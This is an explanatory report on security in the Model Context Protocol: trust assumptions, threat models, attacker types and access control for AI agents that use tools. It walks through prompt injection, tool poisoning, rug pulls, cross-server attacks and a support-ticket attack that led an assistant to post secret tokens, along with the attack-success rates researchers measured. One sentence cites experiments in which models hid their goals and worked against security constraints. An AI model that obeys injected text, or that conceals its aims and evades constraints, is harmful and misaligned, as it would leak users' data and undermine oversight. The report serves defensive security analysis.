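# Trust assumptions, threat models and access control in open protocols that connect AI agents to tools

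## How an AI agent reaches tools through an open protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published it in November 2024. The standard exists because a language model on its own only takes in and produces text. It needs other software to carry out its written requests, such as looking something up in a calendar or sending a message. An AI agent is a model that uses such software to act over several steps on a user's behalf.

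Before MCP, developers had to write new software to connect AI applications to each new data source, and Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* gave this duplication as the reason for a common standard. With a standard, the makers of a calendar service and a chat application each write one program, and the two programs work together even if the companies have never spoken. Most of the security questions arise because users can now connect software whose makers have no contract with each other and no shared understanding of who may do what.

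### Hosts, clients and servers

The host is the application the user runs, such as a chat program or code editor. It contains the model and decides what the model may connect to. A server is a program that offers tools and data through the protocol. A client is the part of the host that holds the connection to one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the code editor Visual Studio Code as an example of a host. The editor creates one client when it connects to a server from the error-tracking service Sentry, and a second when it then connects to a server that reads local files.

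An MCP server can run on the user's own laptop or on a remote machine, and MCP has a way of connecting to each. For a local connection, called stdio, the host starts the server as a process on the same machine and exchanges messages with it through the process's standard input and output. A remote server usually handles many clients at once and exchanges messages over HTTP, the protocol of the web. It can check callers by the usual web methods, and the documentation recommends OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to an account at another service without sharing a password. Both kinds of connection use the same message format.

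A server can offer three kinds of thing, and Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP servers* separates them by who decides when to use them:

- Tools are operations, such as creating a calendar event. The model decides when to call one.
- Resources are read-only data, such as the calendar's contents. The application decides which to fetch and how much of them to show the model.
- Prompts are ready-made templates, such as one for summarising the week's meetings. The user picks one, often from a menu.

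The Model Context Protocol is designed so that servers are very easy to write and the host handles the difficult duties. According to the protocol's official architecture page, the host controls connections, enforces consent and security policy, and assembles the material the model reads. Servers should receive only the information they need, and should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers.

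### One request from start to finish

Suppose a user asks a chat program to find half an hour next week to meet a colleague. The program, the host, is connected to a remote calendar server and a weather server.

Before the model can use the calendar, the host needs a list of the tools the calendar server offers. The host's client sends the server a `tools/list` request, and the server returns an entry for each tool. Each entry has a name, a description of what the tool does and when to use it, and a schema that formally specifies the inputs the tool accepts. One entry might describe a tool that finds free time, given a list of people, a range of dates and a duration. The host does the same with the weather server and merges all the entries into one list for the model.

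The calendar and weather companies each wrote the descriptions of their own tools, and this text is already on its way to the model before the user types anything. The model will rely on it to decide what to do.

The context, which is the text the model works from, now contains both the tool descriptions and the user's request. The model selects the free-time tool and writes a call with the tool's name, the two people, the dates and a duration of thirty minutes. Nothing has happened outside the host yet. The host intercepts the call and identifies the tool's server.

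At this stage, the host may ask the user to approve the call. The tools page of the Model Context Protocol specification (revision 2026-07-28) recommends "a human in the loop with the ability to deny tool invocations". The rule uses "should", which marks a strong recommendation in technical standards, while "must" marks a requirement. The protocol does not prescribe a particular dialogue or screen, so one host may ask about every call and another may ask about none.

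If the call goes ahead, the client sends it to the calendar server as a `tools/call` request. The server looks up both calendars and returns the times when both are free, such as Tuesday at ten and Thursday at three. The host adds this result to the context, and the model uses it to answer the user. If the user had also asked for a booking, the model would write a second call, to a tool that creates events, and the same steps would follow.

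The tool's result is the other place in this run where outside text reaches the model, and it may be harder to trace who wrote that text than who wrote the tool descriptions. A server that returns only free slots passes on little outside text. If it also returns the events around them, it passes on titles and notes that come from whoever sent the invitations, so even an honest calendar company can deliver text written by a stranger.

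Text from the server can also reach the model by routes that did not come up in this example. Resources and prompts both carry such text. So do error messages, since the specification recommends that clients show the model any error from a failed tool so that it can correct itself. A server can also announce mid-conversation that its tools have changed, and the host then typically fetches the new descriptions. A more recent route is the skill, which is written guidance on how to do a particular kind of work. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) introduced this route in public beta in November. Claude loads a skill when a task needs it, and skills update along with the server, so the guidance can change after the user has connected.

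These texts are sent in labelled fields that distinguish descriptions from results. What happens to the labels after that depends on the host and the model. The *Architecture overview* states that MCP covers the exchange of context but does not specify how an application manages that context or uses its model.

### Some security terms

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorisation determines what that person or program may do. The calendar server authenticates the user when it confirms that the request comes from her account. It makes an authorisation decision when it shows her the times her colleague is busy but not what his meetings are about. A server can identify a caller correctly and still let the caller do too much. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) treats authentication failures and authorisation failures as separate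 categories of threat.

Programs usually prove their authority with an access token, a credential that lets its holder make certain requests to a service for a limited time. The chat program might hold a one-hour token for the user's calendar. The token carries named permissions called scopes, such as one for reading events and another for creating them. Revision 2026-07-28 lets a server list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit, so if the user has granted only read access, the model may have no booking tool to call.

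A trust boundary is a point where data or requests pass between parties that should not automatically trust each other. One lies between the host and the calendar server, because the host cannot verify a tool's description from the text alone. Another lies between the calendar server and the people who send invitations. To decide which boundaries need defending, engineers write a threat model, which states who might attack, what they can do, what is protected and what is assumed to be trustworthy. A threat model for the calendar might assume an attacker who wants to read private events and can send invitations but cannot alter the server.

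Such an attacker would probably try prompt injection, in which the model treats an outsider's text as an instruction instead of data. For instance, the notes field of an invitation might contain an instruction to the assistant instead of an agenda. If the model acts on it, the injection has succeeded without a password or token. When the text is in a tool's description or other metadata, the attack is usually called tool poisoning.

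### What "open" and "composable" mean

MCP is open in the sense that anyone may write a client or a server without permission from Anthropic or from the makers of the programs at the other end, but hosts need not accept every server. Anthropic keeps its own directory of servers for Claude, to which developers submit their work. The directory held just over 75 entries in December 2025, while more than 10,000 public servers were active, according to Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation*. By July 2026 it had grown to over 950, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Such a directory is one company's selection, and the protocol neither requires one nor gives it any special standing.

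The architecture page lists composability among the design principles, meaning that any set of servers can work together in one host. The documentation gives the example of a holiday planner with three servers, one for travel, one for weather, and one for calendar and email. The model reads the user's free dates and past trips, searches flights, checks the forecast, books a hotel and sends a confirmation. No server needs any record that the others exist, but the model still passes information between them, such as when it includes dates from the calendar in its request to the travel server.

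The makers coordinate little, which causes small problems such as name clashes. A tool's name only has to be unique within its own server, so two servers may each offer a tool named `search`. The host has to tell them apart, for example by adding a prefix. The server's name for itself is not a reliable prefix, because the protocol does not guarantee that it is unique either.

### From launch to the fifth revision

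David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers created MCP at Anthropic in 2024. The first working version was modest. As the software developer Simon Willison (2024), in *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, described it on launch day, a user could configure the Claude desktop application to run extra processes on the same computer and exchange messages with them. Remote servers came four months later. Each revision of the specification takes a date as its name, and Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), in *Two Years of MCP Builders*, list five:

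| Revision | Main additions |
|---|---|
| 2024-11-05 | The launch version |
| 2025-03-26 | Remote servers and authorisation |
| 2025-06-18 | Questions from a server to the user ("elicitation"); structured output |
| 2025-11-25 | Experimental support for long-running tasks |
| 2026-07-28 | Removal of sessions; a formal framework for extensions |

The rules on authorisation changed along the way and have a history of their own.

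In December 2025 Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had co-founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block as a fund within the non-profit Linux Foundation. MCP's maintainers stayed in charge of its technical direction. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reported having 305 member organisations by 22 October 2026.

The usual measure of MCP's spread is downloads of its software development kits (SDKs), the code libraries for building clients and servers. Monthly downloads were a little over 90 million in November 2025. On 28 July 2026 Anthropic reported more than 400 million, while the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's release post of the same day reported close to half a billion. Soria Parra and Delimarsky report that by 23 November 2026 the thirty-day figure had passed 700 million, with 5 billion downloads since launch. These numbers overstate how many people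 are involved, since automated systems download the same library repeatedly. Tool calls are a closer measure of use. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that calls from ChatGPT users in August were 98 times their January level, but does not give the January number.

### The end of sessions

MCP began as a link between one application and one program on the same machine. A lasting connection worked well for that but badly for large remote services. Under revision 2025-11-25, a client had to complete an opening exchange before calling a remote tool, and the server issued a session identifier during that exchange. Every later request had to carry the identifier, and it had to reach the same copy of the server unless all the copies shared a store of sessions.

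Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records that revision 2026-07-28 removed both the opening exchange and the session. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, and any copy of the server can handle it. A server that needs to keep data between calls, such as the contents of a shopping basket, returns an identifier for it in an ordinary result, and the model supplies that identifier in later calls. The specification's guidance describes such an identifier as "a name, not a capability", so the server should check on every call that the caller may use the basket. If the server does not authenticate its callers, anyone who learns the identifier can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

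The same revision changed how servers make requests to the client. Previously, a server could send a request over an open connection, for instance to ask the user a question or to have the host's model generate text. Now it may do so only while handling a request from the client. The server returns a result indicating that it needs more input, and the client repeats the original call with the answers attached. The benefit, according to the maintainers' notes on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), is that every question the user sees traces back to something the user or the agent started.

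Security researchers at the cloud company Akamai (2026) agreed that the revision eliminates protocol session hijacking and unsolicited prompts from servers, but argued that it leaves developers to build critical security boundaries themselves. Akamai sells security products, so it has some commercial interest in the second conclusion. The guidance on handles supports that conclusion, though, because it leaves each server's author to write the check that stops one customer from opening another's basket.

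### Agent2Agent

MCP connects an agent to tools, while a related open standard, Agent2Agent (A2A), connects agents to other agents. Google announced A2A on 9 April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June, according to the company's *A year of open collaboration* (2026). Each participating agent publishes an "agent card" describing what it can do. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, other agents read the card and hand over tasks without a person arranging the exchange. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added cryptographic signatures to the cards so that a reader can verify whose card it is. The standard does not cover what the receiving agent does internally, including which tools it calls.

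In August 2026 A2A joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. Its reach is harder to judge than MCP's. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports more than 150 supporting organisations, whereas Rijo (2026), in *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)*, found only 5 users among 22 AI firms. Both figures may be right, because an organisation can support the protocol without using it. Engineers at the data company Eon, who put three of their specialist agents behind A2A, would choose it again, but in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* they reported that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person who made the request. For authorisation, this means that the agent receiving a task has to establish by some other means whose permissions apply.

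## What closed enterprise software assumes, and what an open protocol changes

Inside a company, people usually know whose permissions apply to a request, because the company chose the programs and decided how to connect them. For example, an expenses program might send approved claims to a payroll program. The company bought both, its engineers wrote the connection, and the expenses program can send only the few kinds of message the engineers allowed. The security of closed enterprise software rests on six assumptions. Few companies write these assumptions down, because the way they buy and install software makes the assumptions roughly true.

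| Assumption | Why it held in closed software |
|---|---|
| The parties are known and bound by contract. | The company picked each supplier and could sue it or drop it. |
| Integrations are fixed and reviewed before use. | A developer wrote each connection in advance, and any change meant a new release. |
| People read interface documentation, and the program never acts on it. | The payroll manual told a developer what to write. The running program never saw it. |
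| The calling program behaves predictably. | The same approved claim produced the same message every time, so testers could check it. |
| A request with valid credentials expresses the user's intention. | The program sent a payment request only when someone pressed the button for it. |
| Traffic inside the organisation is safer than traffic outside. | A firewall kept strangers out, and the company managed the machines behind it. |

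MCP weakens all six, though some of them only where an organisation lets its staff connect whatever they like.

### How each assumption fares under MCP

A company can still limit its staff to servers from suppliers under contract, and the parties are then as well known as before. But MCP makes it easy to use a server without a contract. Someone who finds a server online can connect it the same afternoon, often with few checks. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) surveyed 127 installation guides and found that 73% told readers to run code straight from GitHub without verifying its integrity. A contract also binds only the server's maker, and not other people whose text reaches the model, such as those who send calendar invitations.

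Review before use is harder to rely on with an open protocol. Schlapbach (2026), in *The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol*, contrasts older connectors, whose functions a developer sets when building the program, with MCP, where the host discovers the available functions while running. A security team may therefore approve a server that later offers different tools. The US National Security Agency (NSA), in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), warned that a server that users already trust can often change its capabilities or its access to data without a new approval. A host can ask for approval again when the list of tools changes, but someone has to build that check.

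The assumption about documentation fails outright. The payroll manual influenced the expenses program only through a developer, who could notice a strange instruction and ignore it. A tool description goes directly to the model and is meant to affect what the model does. *Jumping the line* (2025), an article from the security company Trail of Bits, explains that a malicious description can change the model's behaviour even while the tool is unused, because the host loads descriptions before the user approves any call. This violates users' expectation that a tool is harmless until they approve a call to it.

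The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification (revision 2026-07-28) says developers should treat tool descriptions as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. It also says the protocol cannot enforce its security principles. A tool's input schema still works as it would in closed enterprise software, because ordinary code can check a call against the schema and reject it if it does not fit.

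Testing also reveals less about an agent than about an expenses program, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. The NSA gives the example of one travel assistant that links a request to an earlier email about a holiday and another that treats the request as new. An attacker who can plant content in earlier material such as that email may be able to influence the outcome. Only the model's choice of call is uncertain, because the software around it is as predictable as any other and the client formats every call the same way.

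That choice also affects how the user's credentials are used. In the expenses program, only pressing "approve" produces a payment request. An agent's user writes a sentence, and the model decides which requests to send to carry it out. The access token shows that a request came from a program she authorised, but she may not have wanted that particular request. The token's scopes still limit what the model can do, if the server checks them.

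An MCP server's network location gives little indication of whether it can be trusted. A local server runs on an employee's laptop, behind the firewall and often with access to her files, but a stranger may have written it. Even a server the company wrote may bring in web pages and email from outside. Firewalls still stop outsiders from calling a private server directly.

### Why a login and a guarded perimeter are not enough

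These changes support an argument against relying on the two traditional defences, a login and a guarded network:

1. A login check establishes which account or program a request comes from, and a perimeter check establishes which network it comes from.
2. An agent composes its requests from everything in its context, which can include text by outsiders.
3. The model sometimes follows an outsider's text as though the user had written it.
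4. When this happens, the resulting request carries the user's real credentials and comes from an approved host on the company's own network.
5. Both checks therefore give the same answer for this request as for one the user wanted.

It follows that neither check can stop the unwanted request, and that an organisation using agents needs some further control.

The second premise does not apply to every agent. One that only reads free and busy times from the company's own calendar takes in almost no outside text. But many people want agents specifically to handle their email, documents and web searches. The third premise depends on evidence, but occasional failures are enough to support it, because an attacker can often try many times. Logins are still necessary under this conclusion, because without them an attacker could send the request directly instead of tricking the model.

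### Systems that had already given up some of these assumptions

Much of this would be familiar to anyone who installs software professionally. Package managers, the programs that fetch code libraries for developers, have long delivered code from strangers. Browser extensions also come from strangers, and they can update themselves after installation.

Security engineers had also stopped trusting the internal network years before MCP. *Zero Trust Architecture*, published in 2020 by the US standards agency NIST, explains that attackers who got past a company's perimeter could then move unhindered between its internal systems. Under zero trust, a request from the company's own network has to meet the same requirements as one from anywhere else. A policy decision point applies the company's rules, which may take into account who is asking, from what device and at what time. An enforcement point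 then allows or blocks access. Logging in once does not make all later requests valid, and permission to use one resource does not extend to others. This approach is now well established. For a later practice guide, NIST built 19 example systems with 24 collaborators.

The objection therefore holds for unknown suppliers, changing integrations and unsafe internal networks. It also partly holds for credentials, since zero trust examines each request individually. SecurityWeek's summary of the NIST publication mentions the risk that an attacker could induce software with valid access to act on the attacker's behalf. But callers in these older systems, such as package managers, did not read documentation and act on it.

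Krakauer and Schaad (2026), in *Where Does MCP Security End?*, reply that this difference undermines zero trust as well. Secure systems keep data apart from instructions so that nobody can turn content into a command. The old telephone network broke this rule by sending its control tones down the same line as callers' voices, and hobbyists learned to imitate the tones. Krakauer and Schaad see the same mistake in MCP. Tool descriptions, resources and results enter the context in ordinary language, like the user's instructions, and the model cannot reliably tell them apart. They argue that a model cannot satisfy zero trust if there is any chance it will misinterpret security instructions.

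They also reject the comparison with package managers, because a malicious package leaves code and build records to examine, and cryptographic hashes can show whether a package has been altered. A malicious description takes effect as words in a model's context and, they argue, leaves no such evidence. That claim is slightly too strong, because a host can keep a copy of every description it receives. Still, a harmful sentence may look much like a helpful one, and code-auditing tools were not made to find it.

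The evidence comes from a file-transfer server that a company built with MCP, on which the researchers tried out a scheme for assigning threats to the server, gateway or protocol. The server's access checks worked as expected, for instance by rejecting expired tokens. An attempt to separate data from instructions again by tagging content with its origin failed, because nothing in the protocol carries or recognises such tags. This is a single case without measurements, and the researchers took part in the project they studied. Even if the protocol carried the tags, the model would have to act on them, so the fault lies at least partly with models. Any application that feeds outside text to a model has the same problem, whether or not it uses MCP.

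Whether the problem breaks zero trust depends on where the system checks the agent's tool calls. NIST's standard is less strict than Krakauer and Schaad suggest, since it aims to reduce uncertainty and accepts that nobody can eliminate it. The decision point can also be ordinary code outside the model that treats the agent as untrusted and checks each tool call.

Such code cannot separate trusted from untrusted text once both are in the context, however. NIST gives the example of airport passengers who pass a security checkpoint and then mix in the boarding area, all with the same level of trust. It calls the boarding area an "implicit trust zone" and recommends keeping such zones as small as possible, because the checkpoint has no control over what happens beyond it. The context is such a zone, since it holds both the user's request and a stranger's invitation notes. Krakauer and Schaad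 are therefore right about systems that rely on the model to enforce the rules. Where separate code checks every call, zero trust still limits the damage, though it may let through a harmful call that the user's permissions allow.

### Does MCP reverse the roles of client and server?

The NSA has a different view of what is new, claiming in its May 2026 guidance that MCP "reverses a familiar interaction pattern". Instead of clients requesting data from servers, the agency explains, servers are often expected "to query and sometimes execute actions for the connected clients".

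Part of this describes what servers have always done, such as booking a meeting for a client. In the NSA's own example of a travel assistant, requests also take the usual route, from the application through the client to the server, and the results return the same way.

A smaller part of the protocol did reverse the usual direction of requests, by letting servers send them to clients. Revision 2025-11-25, which the NSA worked from, still allowed this. The message rules in Model Context Protocol (2025), revision 2025-06-18, have requests going "from the client to the server or vice versa". One kind of server request, called sampling, had the host's model generate text from a prompt that the server had written, which gave the server an unusually direct way to put text in the model's input. Clients did not have to support such requests, and each client declared in advance which kinds it accepted.

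Revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol removed the reversal. Servers now "MUST NOT initiate" requests and can ask for input only in their replies. Earlier versions only recommended that servers wait until they were handling a client's request before sending their own, according to the maintainers' notes in Model Context Protocol (2026). Under the protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests*, a server may ask only for kinds of input the client has said it supports and must not assume that the client will comply, but it may ask again each time the client retries. The maintainers are also phasing out sampling. They advise against using it in new software, although it will keep working for at least twelve months.

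So the NSA's literal claim no longer fits the current protocol, but servers have kept much of their influence. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-Round-Trip Results*, the official Ruby library automatically answers a server's embedded requests once a developer has registered code to handle them. That code determines whether the user sees a request. Servers have also never needed to send requests to affect what happens next, because the model already receives their descriptions and results.

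### Does the protocol itself make attacks more successful?

If models confuse data with instructions even without MCP, the protocol may add little danger. Maloyan and Namiot tried to measure how much it adds.

Maloyan and Namiot assembled 847 attack scenarios. They adapted 312 from InjecAgent and 398 from AgentDojo, two existing sets of security tests for agents, and wrote 137 specifically for MCP. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, all from 2024. Four of the five MCP servers handled files, code repositories, databases and Slack messages, and they built the fifth to probe unusual cases in the protocol. For comparison, they also gave the models tools that did the same things through direct function calls, without MCP, and kept the attack text, prompting strategy and network delay the same.

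| Type of attack | Success without MCP | Success with MCP | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions placed in retrieved data | 31.2% | 47.8% | 16.6 |
| Manipulated tool results | 28.4% | 52.1% | 23.7 |
| One server influencing the use of another | 19.7% | 61.3% | 41.6 |
| Attacks through sampling | No equivalent | 67.2% | – |
| Overall | 26.4% | 52.8% | 26.4 |

The paper's abstract gives the increase as "23–41%", which leaves out the smallest difference and presents percentage points as percentages. Sampling attacks have no counterpart without MCP, so the overall comparison also needs some care. When Maloyan and Namiot compared their MCP results with the published results of existing benchmarks, they put the increase at only 7 to 15 points.

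Holding the tools and attack text constant is a sensible design, and the results suggest that something about the MCP version helped the attacks, but it is harder to show that the protocol was responsible. A model receives only the text that a host assembles from protocol messages, and MCP leaves that assembly to the host. If the test software labelled results more clearly in the version with direct function calls, for example, the difference could come from the labelling rather than from MCP. The 41.6-point difference is especially puzzling because a model that calls several functions directly can also have all their results in one context. Repeating the comparison with several hosts, or with one host that presents results in different ways, would help to settle whether the protocol was responsible.

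The paper's analysis of the specification also contains two mistakes. It lists sampling among the capabilities that a server declares, but in Model Context Protocol (2025), revision 2025-03-26, the client declares it. This weakens the paper's argument that a server can announce one set of capabilities and then use sampling without having announced it. The paper also cites a version 1.0 from December 2024, but the launch version was Model Context Protocol (2024), revision 2024-11-05. Neither mistake changes the measured rates, but both make it less certain that the test software followed the real protocol closely.

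*Bridging AI and Software Security* (2025) took a more favourable view of MCP in multi-step attacks. With direct function calls, attacks on models from Microsoft's Azure cloud service succeeded 35% of the time in one step and 95% in five. With MCP, the rate for models from Amazon's cloud service rose from 51% to 91%. The paper interprets the smaller rise as better resilience. But the MCP rate started higher, and the two pairs of figures come from different providers' models, so they cannot isolate the protocol's effect either. The two studies leave open whether MCP makes attacks more likely to succeed. In both, attacks often succeeded without it, which supports the premise that models sometimes follow an outsider's text.

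More capable models do not necessarily resist attacks better. In *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (2025), two types of attack succeeded more often against stronger models, such as Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, than against weaker ones. These two types succeeded only about 20% of the time on average, compared with 76.5% for the most effective type. The models tested date from 2025, so the results are only weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

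Some of Maloyan and Namiot's findings do not depend on the comparison with direct function calls. Attacks succeeded 47.8% of the time with a single MCP server controlled by the attacker, and 78.3% of the time with five servers, one of them hostile. The researchers also varied how freely data could pass between servers. Without restrictions, cross-server attacks succeeded 61.3% of the time and agents completed 94.2% of their tasks. Requiring the user's approval for each transfer cut attack success to 31.7% and task completion to 87.4%. Blocking all transfers cut attack success to 8.7% and task completion to 61.8%. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced attack success only to 47.2%.

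The approval figures are based on the assumption that users read each request carefully, and Maloyan and Namiot acknowledge that tired users may click "Allow" out of habit. The same caution applies to AttestMCP, their proposed extension to the protocol, which adds signed certificates for servers and asks the user to approve transfers. They report that AttestMCP reduces overall attack success from 52.8% to 12.4%. For cross-server attacks, they report a success rate of 8.7% with AttestMCP, the same as for blocking all transfers. In their test of user approval, however, the rate was 31.7%.

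## Attackers, trust boundaries and where each threat can be stopped

Maloyan and Namiot gave their attacker control of a server in some tests, but many attackers have far less access. A stranger who wants to read someone's calendar may only be able to send an invitation. A defence that stops one attacker can be useless against another, so choosing defences starts with deciding which attackers to expect.

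A threat is a harm that might occur, such as a stranger reading a user's private events. A vulnerability is a weakness that makes the harm possible, such as a calendar server that never checks whose events a caller is requesting. The threat model defines which threats are in scope. If it assumes that everyone who sends invitations is honest, malicious invitations are out of scope, even though the language model might still follow instructions in one.

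Published lists often mix threats with vulnerabilities. The *MCP Top 10* from OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of web security risks, includes tool poisoning, which is an attack. It also includes a lack of audit records, a vulnerability that does harm only when something else goes wrong.

### Five kinds of attacker

Between them, the published threat models of MCP describe five kinds of attacker.

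| Attacker | What the attacker can reach | Parties assumed honest |
|---|---|---|
| A malicious server | The model's context, whatever the model sends to the server, and often the user's files if the server runs locally | The user, the host and the other servers |
| An honest server that someone later compromises | The same, plus any permissions and credentials the server has collected | The server's developer, the user and the host |
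| A malicious client | Whatever its access token permits, and anything the server fails to check | The server |
| An outsider who only writes content | Whatever the agent can do for its user, if the model obeys the content | Everyone who runs part of the system |
| Another user of the same server | Other customers' data, if the server separates them badly | The server's operator and the other customers |

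*Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) sorts 16 threats roughly by attacker. It attributes seven to malicious developers, two to external attackers and four to malicious users. The other three, such as running an old version with a known flaw, are weaknesses with no particular attacker. An earlier version sorted threats by the phase of a server's life. The later version dropped this because a developer plants a poisoned description in one phase and it does damage in another.

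A malicious server's main advantage is that the host itself connects to it. Hou and colleagues built two servers with nearly identical names and connected them to a host they had written themselves. The AI application chose between the servers by name and description alone, and when it picked the malicious one, that server could intercept the user's code changes and steal authentication tokens. The test shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. A local server may not need to mislead the model, since according to the Coalition for Secure AI it typically runs with the same privileges as the user who started it.

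Careful review before installation helps against that attacker but not against a server that changes afterwards. In a "rug pull", a developer offers a harmless tool, waits for people to trust it and then changes what it does. Someone who breaks into an honest developer's update system can get the same result. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026) point out in *MCP-DPT* that a registry can only judge the description and interface it receives at submission, so the host may be the first to see the new behaviour. By then the server may hold passwords and tokens for several services, which the Coalition for Secure AI warns that many servers store in one place.

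Server makers, conversely, worry that the client may be hostile. A malicious client can impersonate a legitimate one or skip the step where the host asks the user for approval. Even honest hosts generally let users turn that step off, so a server cannot treat a tool call as proof that a person agreed to it. The Coalition suggests that servers ask for confirmation themselves, but the request and the reply both pass through the client, which could forge the reply. A flaw of this general kind in AI Engine, a WordPress plugin, let attackers gain higher privileges through MCP. It affected more than 100,000 sites before it was patched in June 2025.

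An outsider who only writes content needs no software and no account with the host, just a way to get text into a web page, email or support ticket that the agent will read. This attacker is hard to account for in a threat model because the attack can work even when every party with a formal role in the system is honest and competent.

Users of the same server can harm each other without malice. In May 2025 a flaw in the MCP server of Asana, a company that makes project-management software, mixed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organisations. Information can also leak between customers through a shared model. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes research on services that save work by reusing stored computation when two prompts begin alike. One customer could exploit this reuse to reconstruct large parts of another's prompt. Keeping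 each customer's stored computation separate closes the leak but makes the service somewhat slower.

Which of these attackers matter most depends on where the server runs. The Coalition distinguishes servers on the user's machine, remote servers for a single customer and remote servers that many customers share. On the user's machine, the main boundary is between the server and everything else on the computer, so the Coalition recommends running the server in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can access. A remote server for one customer needs authentication at the boundary with its clients. A shared server also needs strict separation between customers.

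In all five cases, the model is at worst tricked. Krakauer and Schaad add the possibility that the assistant might have aims of its own, citing experiments in which models hid their goals and worked against security constraints. Most lists of MCP threats leave this out, and the Coalition explicitly excludes general questions of model alignment.

### What the catalogues count

| Catalogue | What it counts | Notable omissions |
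|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | 34 numbered threats in 12 categories, MCP-T1 to MCP-T12 | Misinformation, legal compliance, and model safety beyond its effect on security |
| OWASP | 10 risks, MCP01 to MCP10 | Denial of service, in which an attacker exhausts a system's capacity |
| Gaire and colleagues | 8 categories of security failure and 4 of safety failure | Separate security categories for weak logins and missing records |

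The Coalition for Secure AI also sorts its threats by how new they are. It considers seven specific to MCP, such as tool poisoning. Another eight are known threats that take a different form in MCP, such as users approving every request because they see too many. The remaining 19, more than half, are conventional threats such as stolen credentials, which suggests that MCP does not need an entirely new kind of security. However, the Coalition worked from the 2025 revisions of the protocol, so its category for session failures (MCP-T7) partly concerns a mechanism that revision 2026-07-28 removed.

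OWASP's list is much shorter and still in beta, and its wording isn't settled. The sixth entry is "Prompt Injection via Contextual Payloads" on the project's page but "Intent Flow Subversion" in Krakauer and Schaad's paper.

Other catalogues are longer, with 38 categories in *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) and 49 attacks in the list by Rostamzadeh and colleagues. These totals are poor guides to how dangerous MCP is, because they depend on how finely each team divides the same problems. The Coalition, for instance, counts the poisoning of a tool's description separately from the poisoning of its whole schema, while OWASP has a single entry for tool poisoning. Severity scores are no more reliable, as *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026) concedes about its own scores.

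Gaire and colleagues distinguish security failures, which involve unauthorised access or modification, from safety failures, in which the system follows valid instructions and still causes harm. For example, a model might invent a wrong value for one of a tool's inputs and so send private data to a public log, without any attacker. OWASP's list has no obvious place for that accident. The Coalition's entry on overreliance on the model comes closer, since it covers developers who build overly powerful tools and expect the model to use them correctly.

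The distinction is hard to maintain, as Gaire and colleagues acknowledge. They list prompt injection in both halves of their catalogue, as an attack on security and as a failure of the model to resist manipulation. The overlap is more useful than the division for choosing defences, because one control can work against both kinds of threat. For example, a token without permission to delete files prevents a deletion whether an attacker requested it or the model made a mistake.

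### One leak under several labels

Researchers demonstrated in 2025 how a support ticket could make an AI assistant leak a company's secrets from a database hosted by Supabase. (Gaire and colleagues describe it as a real incident, but the Coalition for Secure AI calls it a demonstration.) The attacker posed as a customer and put an instruction to the assistant in a ticket. The database's rules kept support staff from reading the table of secret tokens, but a developer's assistant was connected through MCP with a credential that bypassed those rules. When the developer asked to see the latest ticket, the assistant read the instruction, fetched the tokens and posted them in the ticket's thread, where the attacker could see them.

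In the Coalition's scheme, the ticket best fits "resource content poisoning", under the category for confusing data with instructions (MCP-T4). The powerful credential falls separately under access control, as excessive permissions (MCP-T2). On OWASP's list, the ticket would probably come under MCP06 and the credential under MCP02, which covers privileges that grow beyond what a program needs. Hou and colleagues would attribute the whole event to an external attacker. Gaire and colleagues discuss it twice, as prompt injection and as a conflict between policies, because nobody had given the assistant the database's rule about support staff.

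All of these labels are defensible, but the choice of label affects the repair. A team that records the event as prompt injection will probably look for a filter that recognises suspicious tickets, while one that records it as excessive permission will issue a narrower credential. The narrower credential is more dependable, because read-only access would have prevented the assistant from writing the tokens into the thread, however the attacker worded the ticket.

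### Krakauer and Schaad's three tiers

Krakauer and Schaad try to make such judgements systematic for server developers who want to know which threats they can deal with themselves. For each of OWASP's ten entries, they name the tier where the root cause is best addressed and say how far to trust the available control.

- The server tier covers threats that a developer can observe and counter from inside one server, with code that can be tested.
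- The gateway tier covers threats that ordinary code can counter but that no single server can see in full. They call for a gateway, a program placed between clients and servers to apply an organisation's rules and keep records.
- The protocol tier covers threats that arise because data and instructions mix in the model's context. Krakauer and Schaad argue that only a change to the specification can remove these.

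Four questions about a control then lead to a confidence level:

1. Can a unit test (a small automatic test of one piece of code) prove that the control works? If so, go to question 2. If not, skip to question 3.
2. Can an attacker get around the control without exploiting a bug in it? If not, confidence is High. If so, go to question 3.
3. Does the control work predictably on threats that pass through the server, and fail only on those from outside it? If so, confidence is Medium. If not, go to question 4.
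4. Can an attacker defeat the control by encoding or rephrasing text, or by exploiting the model's unpredictability? If so, confidence is Low. If not, something went wrong earlier and the analyst should start again.

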